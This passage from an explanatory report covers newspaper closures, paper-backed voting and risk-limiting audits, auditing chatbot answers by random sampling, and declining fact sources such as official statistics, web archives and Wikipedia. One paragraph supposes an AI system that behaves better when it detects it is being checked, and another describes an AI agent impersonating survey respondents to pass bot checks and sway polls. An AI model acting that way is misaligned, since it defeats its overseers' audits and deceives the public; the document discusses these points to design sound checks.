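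The third comparison is an attempt to find closures that had nothing to do with the local economy. Craigslist, a website that carries classified advertisements, spread across the country place by place and took advertising away from newspapers. Its arrival raised the chance of a closure by about 10 percentage points. If it had also raised average borrowing costs by, say, 0.5 basis points, the effect per closure would be

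0.5 / 0.10 = 5 basis points

The calculation assumes that Craigslist affected borrowing costs only by closing newspapers. But it must also have hurt the papers that survived, and a paper with less revenue can afford fewer reporters. The method counts any resulting harm as an effect of the closures, so it may overstate the effect of a single closure. This makes the estimate less precise, but it doesn't support the idea that local decline explains all of the rise in borrowing costs. It suggests that part of the damage happens before a paper closes.

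Another comparison by Heese and colleagues seems to be the best answer to the objection. Within the same county, violations rose mainly at sites owned by large companies or by companies that the press covers heavily. A declining local economy should affect obscure companies too, but they lose little scrutiny when the paper closes, because it rarely wrote about them. The rise was also concentrated in counties that had only one paper.

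No single comparison is conclusive, but they agree on the direction of the effect, and each would be wrong for a different reason. They aren't fully independent, since the studies cover many of the same years and use the same Craigslist method. Closing a county's only paper probably causes some harm to public finance and corporate conduct. The size of that harm is much less certain, and the average effects are modest. Averages are also a poor guide to rare, large frauds like Bell's, because a county without a reporter can lose little for ten years and then lose more in the eleventh than the reporter would have cost over the whole period.

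### Rebuilding local news

Medill counted more than 300 local news start-ups in five years, according to a summary posted by Claremont McKenna College. That is about 60 a year, compared with 136 newspaper closures in the latest year. The vast majority of the start-ups are in metropolitan areas, where donors and paying readers are easier to find.

News start-ups are mostly in the wrong places to repair the damage from newspaper closures. Gao and colleagues found no significant effect on borrowing costs when a county with many papers lost one, which suggests that adding an outlet to such a county would do little to lower them. A start-up in a rural county with no reporter would probably do more good than several in Chicago. City start-ups can still be valuable if they cover places like Bell that larger outlets nearby ignore.

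There is little direct evidence on whether start-ups restore what towns lost when their newspapers closed. The turnout study gives some hope because it also covers openings, and a county's first newspaper did raise turnout. But most of those papers opened when newspapers had few rivals for people's attention, and a new website may reach only the residents who already follow politics. Gao and colleagues also checked whether the internet had filled the gap, and found that closures raised borrowing costs by similar amounts in states with high and low internet use. This is evidence against the idea that online access alone replaces a newspaper, but they didn't test whether a website with a paid reporter at council meetings could.

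Philanthropy has paid for much of the rebuilding. In 2023 a group of American foundations started Press Forward, a programme that aimed to give local news more than $500 million over five years. That would pay for perhaps 1,000 reporters for five years, at $100,000 a year each including overheads, or less than one reporter for every three counties.

Public money could last longer, but it can make a newspaper depend on the people it is supposed to watch. Canada and Britain have both tried to reduce that risk. Canada gives qualifying news organisations a tax credit for part of each journalist's salary, so editors don't have to ask a minister for a grant each year, though somebody still has to decide which organisations qualify. In Britain, the BBC uses part of its licence fee to fund about 165 reporters who work for local news organisations and cover councils. This is close to what the town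 in the budget example needs. The council doesn't pay the reporter, and other news outlets can use the stories, which pools knowledge on a small scale.

Subsidies can also disappear quickly. Medill found nine American counties where public radio was the only local news source. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion of federal funding for public broadcasting. Medill's model puts 250 more counties at high risk of becoming news deserts within ten years. The studies of borrowing and violations suggest supporting these at-risk counties first, because keeping a county's last reporter should prevent more harm than adding another to a city. It is also easier to keep a paper that people already read than to start one after they have lost the habit of reading one.

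### Whether AI makes it better or worse

Web traffic to 100 of the largest American newspapers fell by more than 45% in four years, according to the same summary of Medill's report. AI can't have caused all of the decline, because Google introduced AI summaries to its American search results only in May 2024, well into that period. A rural weekly that depends on print advertising may have lost less than these large papers.

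AI summaries probably reduce visits to websites. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to a Google results page with an AI summary and 15% of visits to one without. Google doesn't show summaries at random, so some of the gap may come from the kinds of questions that produce them. Even a smaller effect would be a problem for local news. Residents can learn from an AI system what the council decided only if a reporter or the council published it. But if they get a reporter's findings from the AI system, the news outlet loses visits that helped pay for the reporting.

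AI can also do some of a local reporter's work. It can read every budget, contract and set of minutes that a county publishes and compare them with those of a thousand other counties, which no newspaper ever had the staff to do. In a county where nobody reads these documents now, even an imperfect AI reader would be an improvement. It might flag that a town had refinanced a bond at a loss, or that one contractor kept winning contracts without competition. It could also help a reporter who covers six councils alone find the page that warrants a phone call.

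However, the records have to be true. Before the newspaper investigation, a resident of Bell asked the city what its chief administrator earned, and the city provided a document with a figure far below the real one. An AI system given that document would have had no reason to flag the figure. The reporters got the real figure by demanding the employment contracts under California's public records law.

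## Voting machines: an independent check removed and restored

The *Los Angeles Times* reporters could correct Bell's false salary figure because the city still had the employment contracts. After 2000, many American election officials bought voting machines that left no independent record to check the count against. Nearly all of them have since returned to paper. In the meantime, computer scientists worked out what kind of record can serve as a check on a machine, and statisticians showed how little of it people need to examine.

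### How the paper disappeared

The 2000 presidential election came down to Florida, where officials struggled to interpret punch cards that voters hadn't punched all the way through. Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which paid states to replace punch cards and mechanical lever machines. The act also required voting equipment that disabled people could use. According to MIT Election Lab's *Voting technology*, electronic machines were then among the few systems that let blind people vote privately and without help.

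These direct-recording electronic machines, usually touchscreens, store votes directly in computer memory. Election Data Services' *Almost 55 Million, or One-Third of the Nation’s Voters, Will Face New* (2006), a survey by a consulting firm, found them in 309 counties in 2000 and 1,142 in 2006, more than a third of all counties. The share of registered voters in those counties rose from 12.4% to 38.4%. Some of the machines had printers, so the number of paperless counties was lower.

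The old equipment hadn't always left a paper record either. Lever machines, which 17% of voters used in 2000, recorded votes only on mechanical counters. But another 31% used punch cards, which people could examine afterwards, so Florida's officials were able to argue about what a card meant.

### Why a recount could only repeat the total

Suppose 500 people vote on a paperless machine, 260 for Lee and 240 for Park, but a software fault records 20 of Lee's votes as Park's. The machine reports that Park won 260 to 240. If Lee demands a recount, officials can print the total again, or print all 500 stored votes and add them by hand. Both methods give the same result, because the fault changed the votes before the machine stored them.

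Rivest (2008) wrote in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems* that anyone who questions such a result has "no recourse but to trust" the machine. Appel and Stark point out in *Evidence-Based Elections* that officials can still use the printed total to check that the county correctly added up the totals from its polling places.

Some failures were obvious even without paper records. In one election, a voting system that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes could hold only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. People could notice the loss because there were fewer votes than voters, but that comparison would not reveal a machine that switched votes between candidates, because the total would stay the same.

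A missing paper record is also a problem when the machine counts correctly. In Newser's *Replacing voting machines becomes quagmire in Louisiana*, Mark Lindeman of Verified Voting, a group that tracks voting equipment, says that if someone alleged that paperless machines had been hacked, officials would have no conclusive evidence to rebut the claim.

### How paper came back

Computer scientists campaigned early against paperless voting machines, and state legislatures began to act. Only eight states required paper backups in 2004, but by 2008, 32 had paper ballots or printers statewide, according to Computerwoche's *E-voting report*. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the share of voters using electronic machines fell that year for the first time since 1980, from 38% to 32%. Counties from California to Florida put thousands of touchscreens into storage because officials feared hackers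 and were tired of glitches, according to The New York Sun's *Record Number of U.S. Voters To Use Paper Ballots*.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Direct Recording Electronic Voting Machine (DRE) Controversy* questioned whether paper was the answer. It argued that many of the problems were procedural and that printers attached to the machines were largely unproven. Later experiments supported its doubts about printers.

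Progress then slowed. The number of jurisdictions with paperless machines fell by only 3% between 2008 and 2016, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission. Sullivan (2016), in *Despite flaws, paperless voting machines remain widespread in the U.S*, reported that one in four registered voters still lived in areas with paperless machines in 2016, the year suspected Russian hackers broke into political groups and state voting systems. In 2018 the federal government urged states to replace the machines. More than half of the voters who had used electronic machines in 2016 were due to have new equipment by the 2020 election, according to Clark (2020), in *Methods for on-site voting are shifting back to paper ballots*.

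| Year | Registered voters in places with a paper record | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | At least 61% | Punch cards, scanned ballots and hand-counted ballots |
| 2006 | At least 49% | The same, leaving out electronic machines with printers |
| 2008 | At least 57% | Counties relying on paper ballots |
| 2016 | 75% | Everywhere except paperless areas |
| 2022 | 95% | Everywhere except paperless areas |
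| 2026 | 96% (estimate) | Voters likely to have a paper record they can check |

The figures come from several organisations that counted differently, so small changes mean little. The 2026 estimate, from the Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security*, may slightly understate the share of voters with a paper record. It puts 4% of voters on paperless machines, but MIT Election Lab says only Louisiana still uses them, and Louisiana had 1.7% of US registered voters in 2006.

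Fear of interference probably did most to speed up the change after 2016, though many of the machines were also wearing out by then. Federal money probably mattered less than it had after 2000, when Congress put about $3 billion into new voting technology. SC Magazine's *Who's in Charge* reports that Louisiana received $5.9 million from a later round of $380 million for the states, about a tenth of the $60 million it expected to need. Votebeat's *Trump wants to 'go back to paper ballots.'* reports that the other counties that were slow to switch tended to be rural and short of money.

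### Why Louisiana lagged

Louisiana bought most of its machines in 2005, and some are about 35 years old. Officials can recount only postal ballots, but 93% of voters vote in person, according to BIZ Magazine's *PAR* (2022), a commentary by a Louisiana research group.

The state has tried to replace the machines twice. In 2018 it chose Dominion Voting Systems, but a competitor complained that the bidding was unfair and the governor's administration voided the award. The second attempt collapsed in 2021. Rival companies again complained of favouritism, and supporters of Donald Trump used false claims about the 2020 election to campaign against voting-machine companies, according to *Louisiana courts more voting system vendors ahead of 2028 elections* (Muller, 2026). Some legislators who believed those claims then wrote a law requiring a paper record of every ballot, so the claims helped to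 make the return to paper compulsory after helping to delay it.

Louisiana buys one voting system for the whole state, and the last failed contract was worth up to $100 million. That may explain why losing bidders fought so hard, since in most states a company that loses in one county can bid in another.

The new law also added public demonstrations, a commission and a certification process. KEDM's *Procurement Solicitation issued for new voting system network* (2026) reported that the state certified six products in 2025, reopened certification in June 2026 and invited companies to negotiate in October. The state was still evaluating machines in December, according to WBRZ's *Louisiana moves closer to choosing new voting machines* (2026). Officials hope to use the new system in some parishes in 2027 and expect the full change to take two to three years.

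Local officials also worry about keeping stored paper dry, because Louisiana is hot and humid and more than 600 of its polling places have no climate control.

### Software independence

The standard that now guides American voting equipment comes from *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (2006), by Ronald Rivest, a computer scientist at MIT, and John Wack, who worked at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Rivest and Wack call a voting system software-independent if no software fault or tampering, even one that escapes notice, can alter the outcome of an election *undetectably*.

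The definition allows software to have undiscovered faults, but if a fault changes the result, people must have some way to discover this without trusting the software. Rivest suggests testing a system by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace every program in it. If the adversary could then change the winner without fear of detection, the system is software-dependent.

A system is *strongly* software-independent if people can also correct the error without rerunning the election. Suppose a touchscreen machine prints each vote for the voter to check. If the law lets officials treat the printouts as the official ballots, they can count them to find and correct a wrong result. If the printouts can only show that something went wrong, the system meets only the basic standard, and voters may have to vote again.

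The council's AI summary meets the strong standard as long as the adopted budget still exists, because anyone can then discover that £4.2 million is wrong and find the right figure without asking the council to vote again. An AI-written record of a meeting that nobody taped doesn't meet even the basic standard.

Rivest sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Inspecting the software is still useful, but proving a large program free of faults is practically impossible, and officials would also have to show that every machine was running the approved program.

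### Why a second program isn't enough

One alternative to paper is to have two electronic systems from different companies record every vote. Earlier federal guidelines allowed this, but Rivest and Wack recommended dropping the option because the result would still depend on software.

In 2010 a federal advisory committee asked a working group to look again for ways to audit elections without requiring a particular technology. NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* found no paperless option that ruled out undetectable errors. Requiring two people to approve a payment works because they are unlikely to make the same mistake or join in the same fraud. But two programs written by separate teams can share components, such as an operating system or standard code for reading memory cards. A fault in a shared component can make both programs fail together, much as AI models from different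 companies can make the same errors.

The two systems could share data as well as code. Both need a list of candidates and their positions on the ballot. If they share a list with two names swapped, both will record the same wrong votes, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

The working group also pointed out that only the voters know whether a machine recorded their votes correctly. If every record of a vote contains the same error, no later audit can find it. Voters therefore have to check the record before they leave the polling place.

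### How a risk-limiting audit works

Paper is useful only if somebody looks at it, and counting every ballot by hand is slow. A risk-limiting audit usually needs only a small sample. It guarantees that if the reported winner is wrong, the audit has at least a set chance of correcting the result. The remaining chance of failure is the risk limit. With a risk limit of 5%, an audit corrects a wrong result at least 95% of the time, provided that the paper itself is trustworthy. The procedure has five steps:

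1. Officials keep the ballots secure and list how many are in each box. They count the paper itself, because relying on the voting system's count would mean trusting the system they are checking.
2. They publish the machine totals, so that nobody can quietly change them later.
3. Someone rolls dice in public to produce a starting number, which a program uses to choose ballots at random.
4. People find those ballots and read them by eye.
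5. If the sample is convincing enough, the audit stops. Otherwise officials draw more ballots, and continue to a full hand count if necessary. The result of a full count replaces the machine's.

Officials must publish the totals before rolling the dice. Appel and Stark cite a case in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, where officials learned which precincts would be recounted and altered those precincts' tallies so that the recount would find no discrepancies.

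Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026 by rolling 20 ten-sided dice (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). One of the audited races was for the US Senate, which James Talarico had won by 12 percentage points.

### How many ballots it takes

The number depends mainly on the margin *m*, the winner's lead as a share of the ballots. A 10-point lead gives *m* = 0.1.

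The simplest method, ballot polling, uses only the paper. In a race between two candidates, auditors keep a score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 1 + m for each ballot that favours the reported winner and by 1 − m for each that favours the loser. If the reported winner really tied or lost, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so auditors with a 5% risk limit can stop when it does. If the reported margin is right, the natural logarithm of the score rises by about m²/2 per ballot on average. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, which gives

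average number of ballots ≈ 3 / (m²/2) = 6/m²

The other method, a comparison audit, needs a machine that keeps a record of each ballot and lets people find the matching piece of paper. Misreading one ballot can inflate the winner's lead by at most two votes, by taking one from the loser and giving it to the winner. For a 10-point lead to be false, at least 5% of the machine's records must therefore be wrong, or m/2 in general. The chance that *n* random ballots include none of the wrong ones is at most (1 − m/2)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

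number of ballots ≈ 3 / (m/2) = 6/m

Auditors usually add about 4% to the sample size, bringing it to about 6.2/m, so that a small error in the sample doesn't force them to check many more ballots.

| Winner's lead | Drawing ballots alone | Comparing each ballot with the machine's record |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 31 |
| 10% | 600 | 62 |
| 2% | 15,000 | 311 |
| 0.5% | 240,000 | 1,245 |

Halving the lead doubles the number of ballots that a comparison audit must check and quadruples the number for ballot polling. Appel and Stark use a slightly more cautious 7/m for comparison. They calculated that in California's 2018 primary for governor, with about 7 million ballots cast, a comparison audit would have needed about 80 ballots and ballot polling 443. The polling figure is lower than 6/m² because many ballots were for other candidates. They estimate that finding and reading one ballot takes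 about two minutes, so 443 would take about 15 hours.

The size of the electorate hardly affects how many ballots an audit needs to check. With a 5% risk limit, ballot polling could confirm a 12-point lead with about 420 ballots on average, even in a race with roughly 10 million votes, like the one in Texas. A full count would add little when the lead is that large, though critics there, including the former CBS correspondent Lara Logan, called for one because the audit examines only a fraction of the votes. Logan also wanted officials to check that the voters were eligible, which a sample of ballots can't show. Appel and Stark agree that eligibility and the security of the ballots need separate checks.

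### What paper hasn't fixed

About 69% of voters in 2026 were expected to mark a paper ballot by hand, and 27% to use a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen that prints the voter's choices. The printout is an independent record only if the voter reads it. Appel and Stark cite a study of a 2018 election in Tennessee in which 47% of voters didn't look at their printouts. The rest looked at ballots with 18 contests for an average of 3.9 seconds. In an experiment where the devices were programmed to change one vote on each ballot, only 7% of voters noticed.

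If a hacked device changed 5% of the votes in a contest and 7% of the affected voters noticed, about one voter in 285 would complain. Officials couldn't tell whether those voters were right or had pressed the wrong button, and they would be unlikely to cancel an election over so few complaints. A risk-limiting audit would then confirm the wrong winner, because the paper records would show the same altered votes as the machine's count.

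Rivest counts ballot-marking devices as software-independent because he assumes enough voters check their printed ballots. Appel and Stark consider that assumption false and the devices unacceptable. The experiments support Appel and Stark for most voters, but some disabled voters can't mark paper by hand. Keeping the devices mainly for people who need them, as many places do, limits how many votes a hacked device could change.

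A good record doesn't ensure a good check. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, distinguish a system that people *can* verify from an election that somebody *has* verified. Fewer than 25 states required any audit of the count in 2008, and 44 did by 2020. According to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, 36 states required traditional audits as of August 2026, but only seven required risk-limiting ones.

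Many traditional audits check a fixed share of ballots or precincts, no matter how close the race is. Suppose machines in 20 of a state's 500 precincts misreport enough votes to change the winner. An audit of five precincts (1%) would miss all 20 about 81% of the time. Even if it found one, the law might not require officials to look further.

The federal guidelines have included software independence since 2021, but they are voluntary. A 2025 executive order by President Trump would have required new voting systems to produce paper records that voters could check, but a judge ruled that this part of the order exceeded the president's authority.

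### Sampling AI answers

People can check AI output in much the same way. Suppose a council's chatbot has answered 10,000 questions from residents. A clerk picks 300 answers at random, compares each with the council's records and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* answers would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n, so the clerk can be 95% confident that the error rate is below

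3 / 300 = 1%

Up to about 100 of the 10,000 answers could still be wrong, or about 160 if the clerk had found one error. Checking the 300 sampled answers at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, and would take no longer if the chatbot had answered 10 million questions.

The clerk must also be good at spotting errors. A clerk who catches only 60% of them, like the newspaper's checkers in the earlier example, can conclude only that the error rate is below 3 / (0.6 × 300), or 1.7%.

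An election audit can replace a wrong result, but checking a sample of AI answers corrects only the errors in that sample. The council could borrow the last step of a risk-limiting audit by setting a limit in advance on the number of errors it would accept. If a sample exceeded that limit, staff would check every answer or withdraw them all. The council would also need a new sample after each update to the AI system, since the old sample describes only the earlier version.

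Sampling fails completely where there is no primary record. If an AI system interviews people who apply for benefits and keeps only its own notes, a checker can compare the decision with the notes but not with what the applicant said, however many cases are checked. Paperless voting machines had the same problem. The council would have to record the interviews, or have applicants confirm the notes before they leave. The experience with printouts suggests that many would confirm the notes without reading them.

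Rare but grave errors are also hard to catch this way. To be 95% confident that a system gives dangerous medical advice less than once in 100,000 answers, people would have to check 300,000 answers and find no such advice. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours of work. If errors occurred at that rate, a sample of 300 answers would have only a 0.3% chance of including one. A hospital would do better to check every answer on the most dangerous topics, such as drug doses for infants, and sample the rest.

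A system that can detect when people are checking it may give better answers during checks than at other times. Election officials faced this problem when they tested voting machines by casting practice votes on election day. Rivest objected that someone could signal to malicious software that a test was under way, and the software would then count correctly. Random audits of real votes largely avoid the problem, because the machine has already reported its totals before auditors randomly choose which votes to check.

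The same order works for AI. The council should store the chatbot's answers to real questions where neither the chatbot nor its supplier can alter them, and only then choose which to check. Test questions written by the council are less reliable evidence, because the chatbot might recognise them. Checks that follow a pattern, such as the first 20 answers every Monday, are also less reliable.

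## The condition of fact sources that do not depend on AI

A clerk who checks a sample of a chatbot's answers needs sources to compare them with. The clerk can check an answer about roads against the council's accounts, but residents also ask how many people are out of work, what a minister's website said last spring, or whether a video of an explosion is real. To check those answers, the clerk depends on statistical offices, web archives, reference sites and fact-checkers. Many of these are in worse condition than they were ten years ago, partly because of AI and partly for other reasons.

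### Official statistics

People count as unemployed if they have no job and are looking for one. Payroll records leave them out and many never claim benefits, so governments have to survey people to count them. In the United States, the Census Bureau interviews households on behalf of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Labour Force Survey.

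Fewer households and employers now respond to federal surveys. According to GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), the response rate between 2015 and 2025 fell from 87% to 69% for the American household survey and from 62% to 42% for the employer survey, which produces the monthly jobs count. The household rate dropped to 64%, the lowest in recent history, in November 2025 after a 43-day government shutdown, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys*. One possible cause, according to the Atlanta Fed's *More than missing data* (2026), is that the Census Bureau did less to contact households before their first interview.

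Response rates for Britain's Labour Force Survey fell further, from 39% in 2019 to 13% in 2023, according to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*. In early 2026 the ONS put the rate for Great Britain at 25.1%.

A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer resemble those who don't. If they differ, the error in the result is

share who don't answer × (rate among those who answer − rate among those who don't)

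Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment is 4% among people who answer a survey and 6% among people who don't. The survey would understate unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points if 87% of people answered, but by 1.5 points if only 25% did, an error that could hide a recession.

Statisticians reduce this error by giving more weight to groups that answer less, such as young renters. That works only if the people who answer resemble the people in their group who don't. The ONS can partly test this using people who answer once and then drop out. Unemployed people made up 2.2% of those who had dropped out after a year and 1.8% of those who were still answering. That gap is small, but the ONS can't learn anything from it about people who never answered.

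Studies that GAO reviewed found little such bias in the US unemployment rate, though none covered the years after 2021. The loss of precision is clearer. Until April 2025, the BLS required the survey to be precise enough for a change of 0.2 percentage points in unemployment to be statistically significant. It then relaxed the threshold to 0.3 points.

### How long a survey takes to repair

Britain has already had to rebuild its labour survey. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) stopped publishing figures from it between October 2023 and February 2024 because the data had become too poor. The ONS then raised payments to households from £10 to £50, hired interviewers and resumed in-person visits, according to Economics Observatory's *Labour market statistics*. It also approached more households. The number of people in the data rose from about 44,000 in mid-2023 to 80,000 in early 2026,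 close to the 84,000 of late 2019, according to the ONS.

A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't make the people who answer more typical. Changes to the survey also take effect slowly, because each household stays in it for a year. The ONS says some changes take at least 15 months to reach the estimates in full. Its most likely date for switching to a new survey is November 2027, four years after the old one failed, according to Allwork.Space's *U.K. Delays Labor Market Survey Overhaul To 2027* (2026).

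Doubts about the unemployment figures persist. In *We don’t know how many people are unemployed*, Curtis (2026), a Labour MP and former pollster, points out that the official unemployment rate fell to 4.6% in November while benefit claims rose and tax records listed 32,000 fewer employees. These sources measure different things, so they can all be right, but Curtis says they now diverge more often.

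Curtis also reports that the ONS has almost doubled its estimate of productivity growth in the decade after the financial crisis. An AI system trained on years of articles about Britain's poor productivity will have learned the old figure, as will most of the people who might check its answers.

The weakness doesn't extend to everything the ONS publishes. In September 2026, the CfM-NIESR survey *The Quality and Usefulness of ONS Statistics* asked a panel of economists how much confidence they had in the office's figures. About half of the 18 who answered had low or very low confidence in labour market statistics, but three-fifths had high confidence in consumer price statistics.

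### Staff and political pressure

President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. He accused her, without evidence, of manipulating it. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports no evidence of manipulation since then either, and says the agency has kept publishing bad news. McEntarfer's successor, Brett Matsumoto, is a career economist. Hours before the Senate confirmed him in August 2026, the BLS announced its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing.

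The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revises its monthly jobs count as part of checking its own work, though some people find the revisions suspicious. The first count uses only the employers who reply in time. The BLS revises it as more replies arrive, and once a year compares it with unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97% of jobs. For July 2023, the first estimate of 187,000 new jobs eventually became 148,000. State agencies supply the insurance records, so a BLS commissioner who inflated the monthly count would have to explain a gap within about a year or falsify the comparison too. The unemployment rate can't be checked this way, because no set of records lists everyone who is looking for work.

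Staff losses may do more damage than political pressure has so far. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the BLS had 2,321 employees in 2024 and 1,846 in July 2026. All 13 of the main US statistical agencies have lost staff since January 2025, and the education statistics agency shrank from about 100 people to 12. Seven of the agencies have resumed hiring. But Mutikani reports that more than a third of senior posts at the BLS were vacant at the start of 2026, and that most of the jobs it has advertised are entry-level.

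The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) declined without a political leader firing its officials. UK Parliament's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee blamed a toxic culture among the agency's senior staff and criticised its board and the Cabinet Office for not acting when problems emerged. The chair of the board and the National Statistician both stepped down during the inquiry.

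Some gaps are permanent. Nobody interviewed American households about October 2025 because of the government shutdown, so that month will never have an official unemployment rate. The survey can't be redone years later, as a forensic test on a stored sample can, because people in 2027 can't reliably recall whether they looked for work in a particular week of 2025.

### AI agents that answer surveys

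Respondents to online surveys may now be programs. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that filled in questionnaires while keeping to an invented age, income and political outlook. The agent passed 99.8% of the checks that researchers use to catch bots and careless people. Westwood calculated that adding 10 to 52 of its responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to change the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

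So few false answers would be enough mainly because the leads were small. In a poll of 1,500 people, a one-point lead is 15 people, so 16 false answers would reverse it, at a cost of 80 cents. A pollster should never have relied on a lead that narrow. But reversing a ten-point lead would take only 151 false answers and cost less than $8, if the agent could get into the sample that often.

Fake respondents have much more trouble getting into official surveys, because the statistical office picks addresses at random and nobody can volunteer. The remaining risk is that a household hands the questionnaire to an AI assistant, which may guess the answers. This will become easier as surveys move online. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to add an online option in 2027, and Britain's statistical office asks people to answer its new survey online first. Interviewers cost more, but they can at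 least confirm that they are talking to a person.

Commercial polls also depend on official statistics. Pollsters weight their samples to match the population by age, sex and region, using proportions from censuses and large government surveys. If the official figures are wrong, the polls will share the error, so agreement among them will be weak evidence that they are accurate.

### Archives and securely dated records

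Suppose the council notices its mistake and changes £4.2 million to £2.4 million on its website without comment. Only a copy of the old page can show what residents had read. The Internet Archive, an American non-profit, saves public web pages and lets anyone look them up by date. Its collection passed one trillion pages in October 2025. Reporters, lawyers and Wikipedia editors rely on it because web pages often disappear. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of pages from 2013 had disappeared within ten years.

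News publishers have begun to block the Internet Archive because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from it without paying. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism, counted 241 news sites in nine countries that disallowed at least one of the Archive's crawlers (programs that copy pages). The owner of *USA Today* owns 87% of those sites, so a few executives made most of these decisions and could reverse them quickly. The company's many local papers are also the ones whose articles other libraries are least likely to save.

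The publishers' complaint is reasonable, since an archive that gives articles away can reduce their sales. An archive could copy pages now and release them years later, when they have little commercial value. National libraries already do something similar. The British Library collects British websites under a legal power but lets people see most of them only on library premises. Relying on one institution is risky, however. A cyberattack in October 2023 took the British Library's web archive offline for more than a year.

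Web crawlers can save web pages, which show much the same text to everybody, but they cannot save the answers a chatbot composes for one person, which the public never sees. Full Fact's staff found chatbots giving outdated figures only because they had asked the same questions every day and kept the replies. Unless an AI company stores its answers and lets outsiders examine a sample, nobody can work out later what a town's residents learned from its chatbot before an election.

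Text and pictures from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 have gained a new use in checking facts. They are useful for much the same reason as steel made before 1945, which builders of radiation detectors have long sought because later steel contains traces of fallout from nuclear tests. If a supposed historical fact appears in chatbot answers and on hundreds of recent websites but in nothing older, a chatbot may have invented it. Old records can still be wrong, since people forged documents and doctored photographs long before AI. They also can't be used to check events after 2022, so each year they cover less of what people want to know.

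The date has to be secure, but anyone can change a file's own date. One solution uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. By publishing the fingerprint, an archive can prove that the file existed by that day without revealing its contents. In 1995 the company Surety began printing such fingerprints in the *New York Times* every week. To backdate a file, a forger would have to replace the newspaper in every library that holds it. The method is cheap enough for any council to use on its records, but it can't prove that a record existed before the council started using it.

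### Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

Wikipedia's rules require editors to summarise what others have published, so it is not a primary record. But anyone can look up every earlier version of an article, who changed it, which source they cited and who objected. A reader who doubts a chatbot's answer has no comparable history to inspect.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that the site's human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. The fall became visible only after the foundation improved its detection of bots, many of which had been counted as people. The foundation attributes the fall to AI answers and to people seeking information on social media, but total page views don't show how much each contributed.

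*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) compared articles that resembled ChatGPT's output with articles that didn't, to try to isolate the effect of AI. After ChatGPT's launch, views and edits of newly created, popular articles fell more for those that resembled its output. AI therefore probably caused some of the 8% decline, but nobody has established how much.

Readers who get Wikipedia's content through a chatbot may be no worse informed, but Wikipedia would later have fewer editors and donors, because both come from the people who read the site. AI also writes some of the articles, and an article written by a chatbot can't independently check what that chatbot says. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) estimated that more than 5% of new English articles in August 2024 contained substantial AI-generated text. They set their detectors to flag only 1% of older articles,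 so few of the new articles flagged should be false alarms.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has declined far more. Its users asked more than 200,000 questions a month at the peak in 2014, roughly 100,000 a month by late 2022, and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. So the number had already fallen by about half before ChatGPT was released, partly because many questions already had answers and moderators were strict with newcomers.

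The later fall is too steep to be a continuation of that trend. If questions had kept halving every eight years, the site would still have received about 77,000 a month at the end of 2025. A comparison with similar sites also points to AI. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity fell by 25% relative to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little help, and to Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to it. Better AI and the site's own decline probably both contributed to the rest of the fall, since people stop asking questions where nobody answers.

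Losing new Stack Overflow answers hurts programmers less than losing a similar source would hurt most people, because programmers can run code to see whether it works. They still lose a way to check what running the code doesn't settle, such as whether a method is secure. The site's old answers can still be downloaded, but they don't cover software released since people stopped asking questions there.

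### Fact-checkers

Fact-checkers call the people involved, find the document behind a claim and publish what they learn. In 2025, the Duke Reporters' Lab, which keeps the standard count, found 443 active fact-checking projects worldwide, 2% fewer than the year before. Like counts of newspapers, this total could hold steady even as the projects do less fact-checking.

Funding is more likely to be a problem. Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026), in *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society*, trace the field's rapid growth in the 2010s to funding from social media companies, especially Meta. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and rely on Community Notes, which users write and rate. Stremlau and colleagues describe a financial crisis among fact-checkers, at least in the United States. But Meta's rules didn't allow the fact-checkers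 it funded to check politicians' speech, so losing its money may have weakened checks on rumours and scams more than checks on governments.

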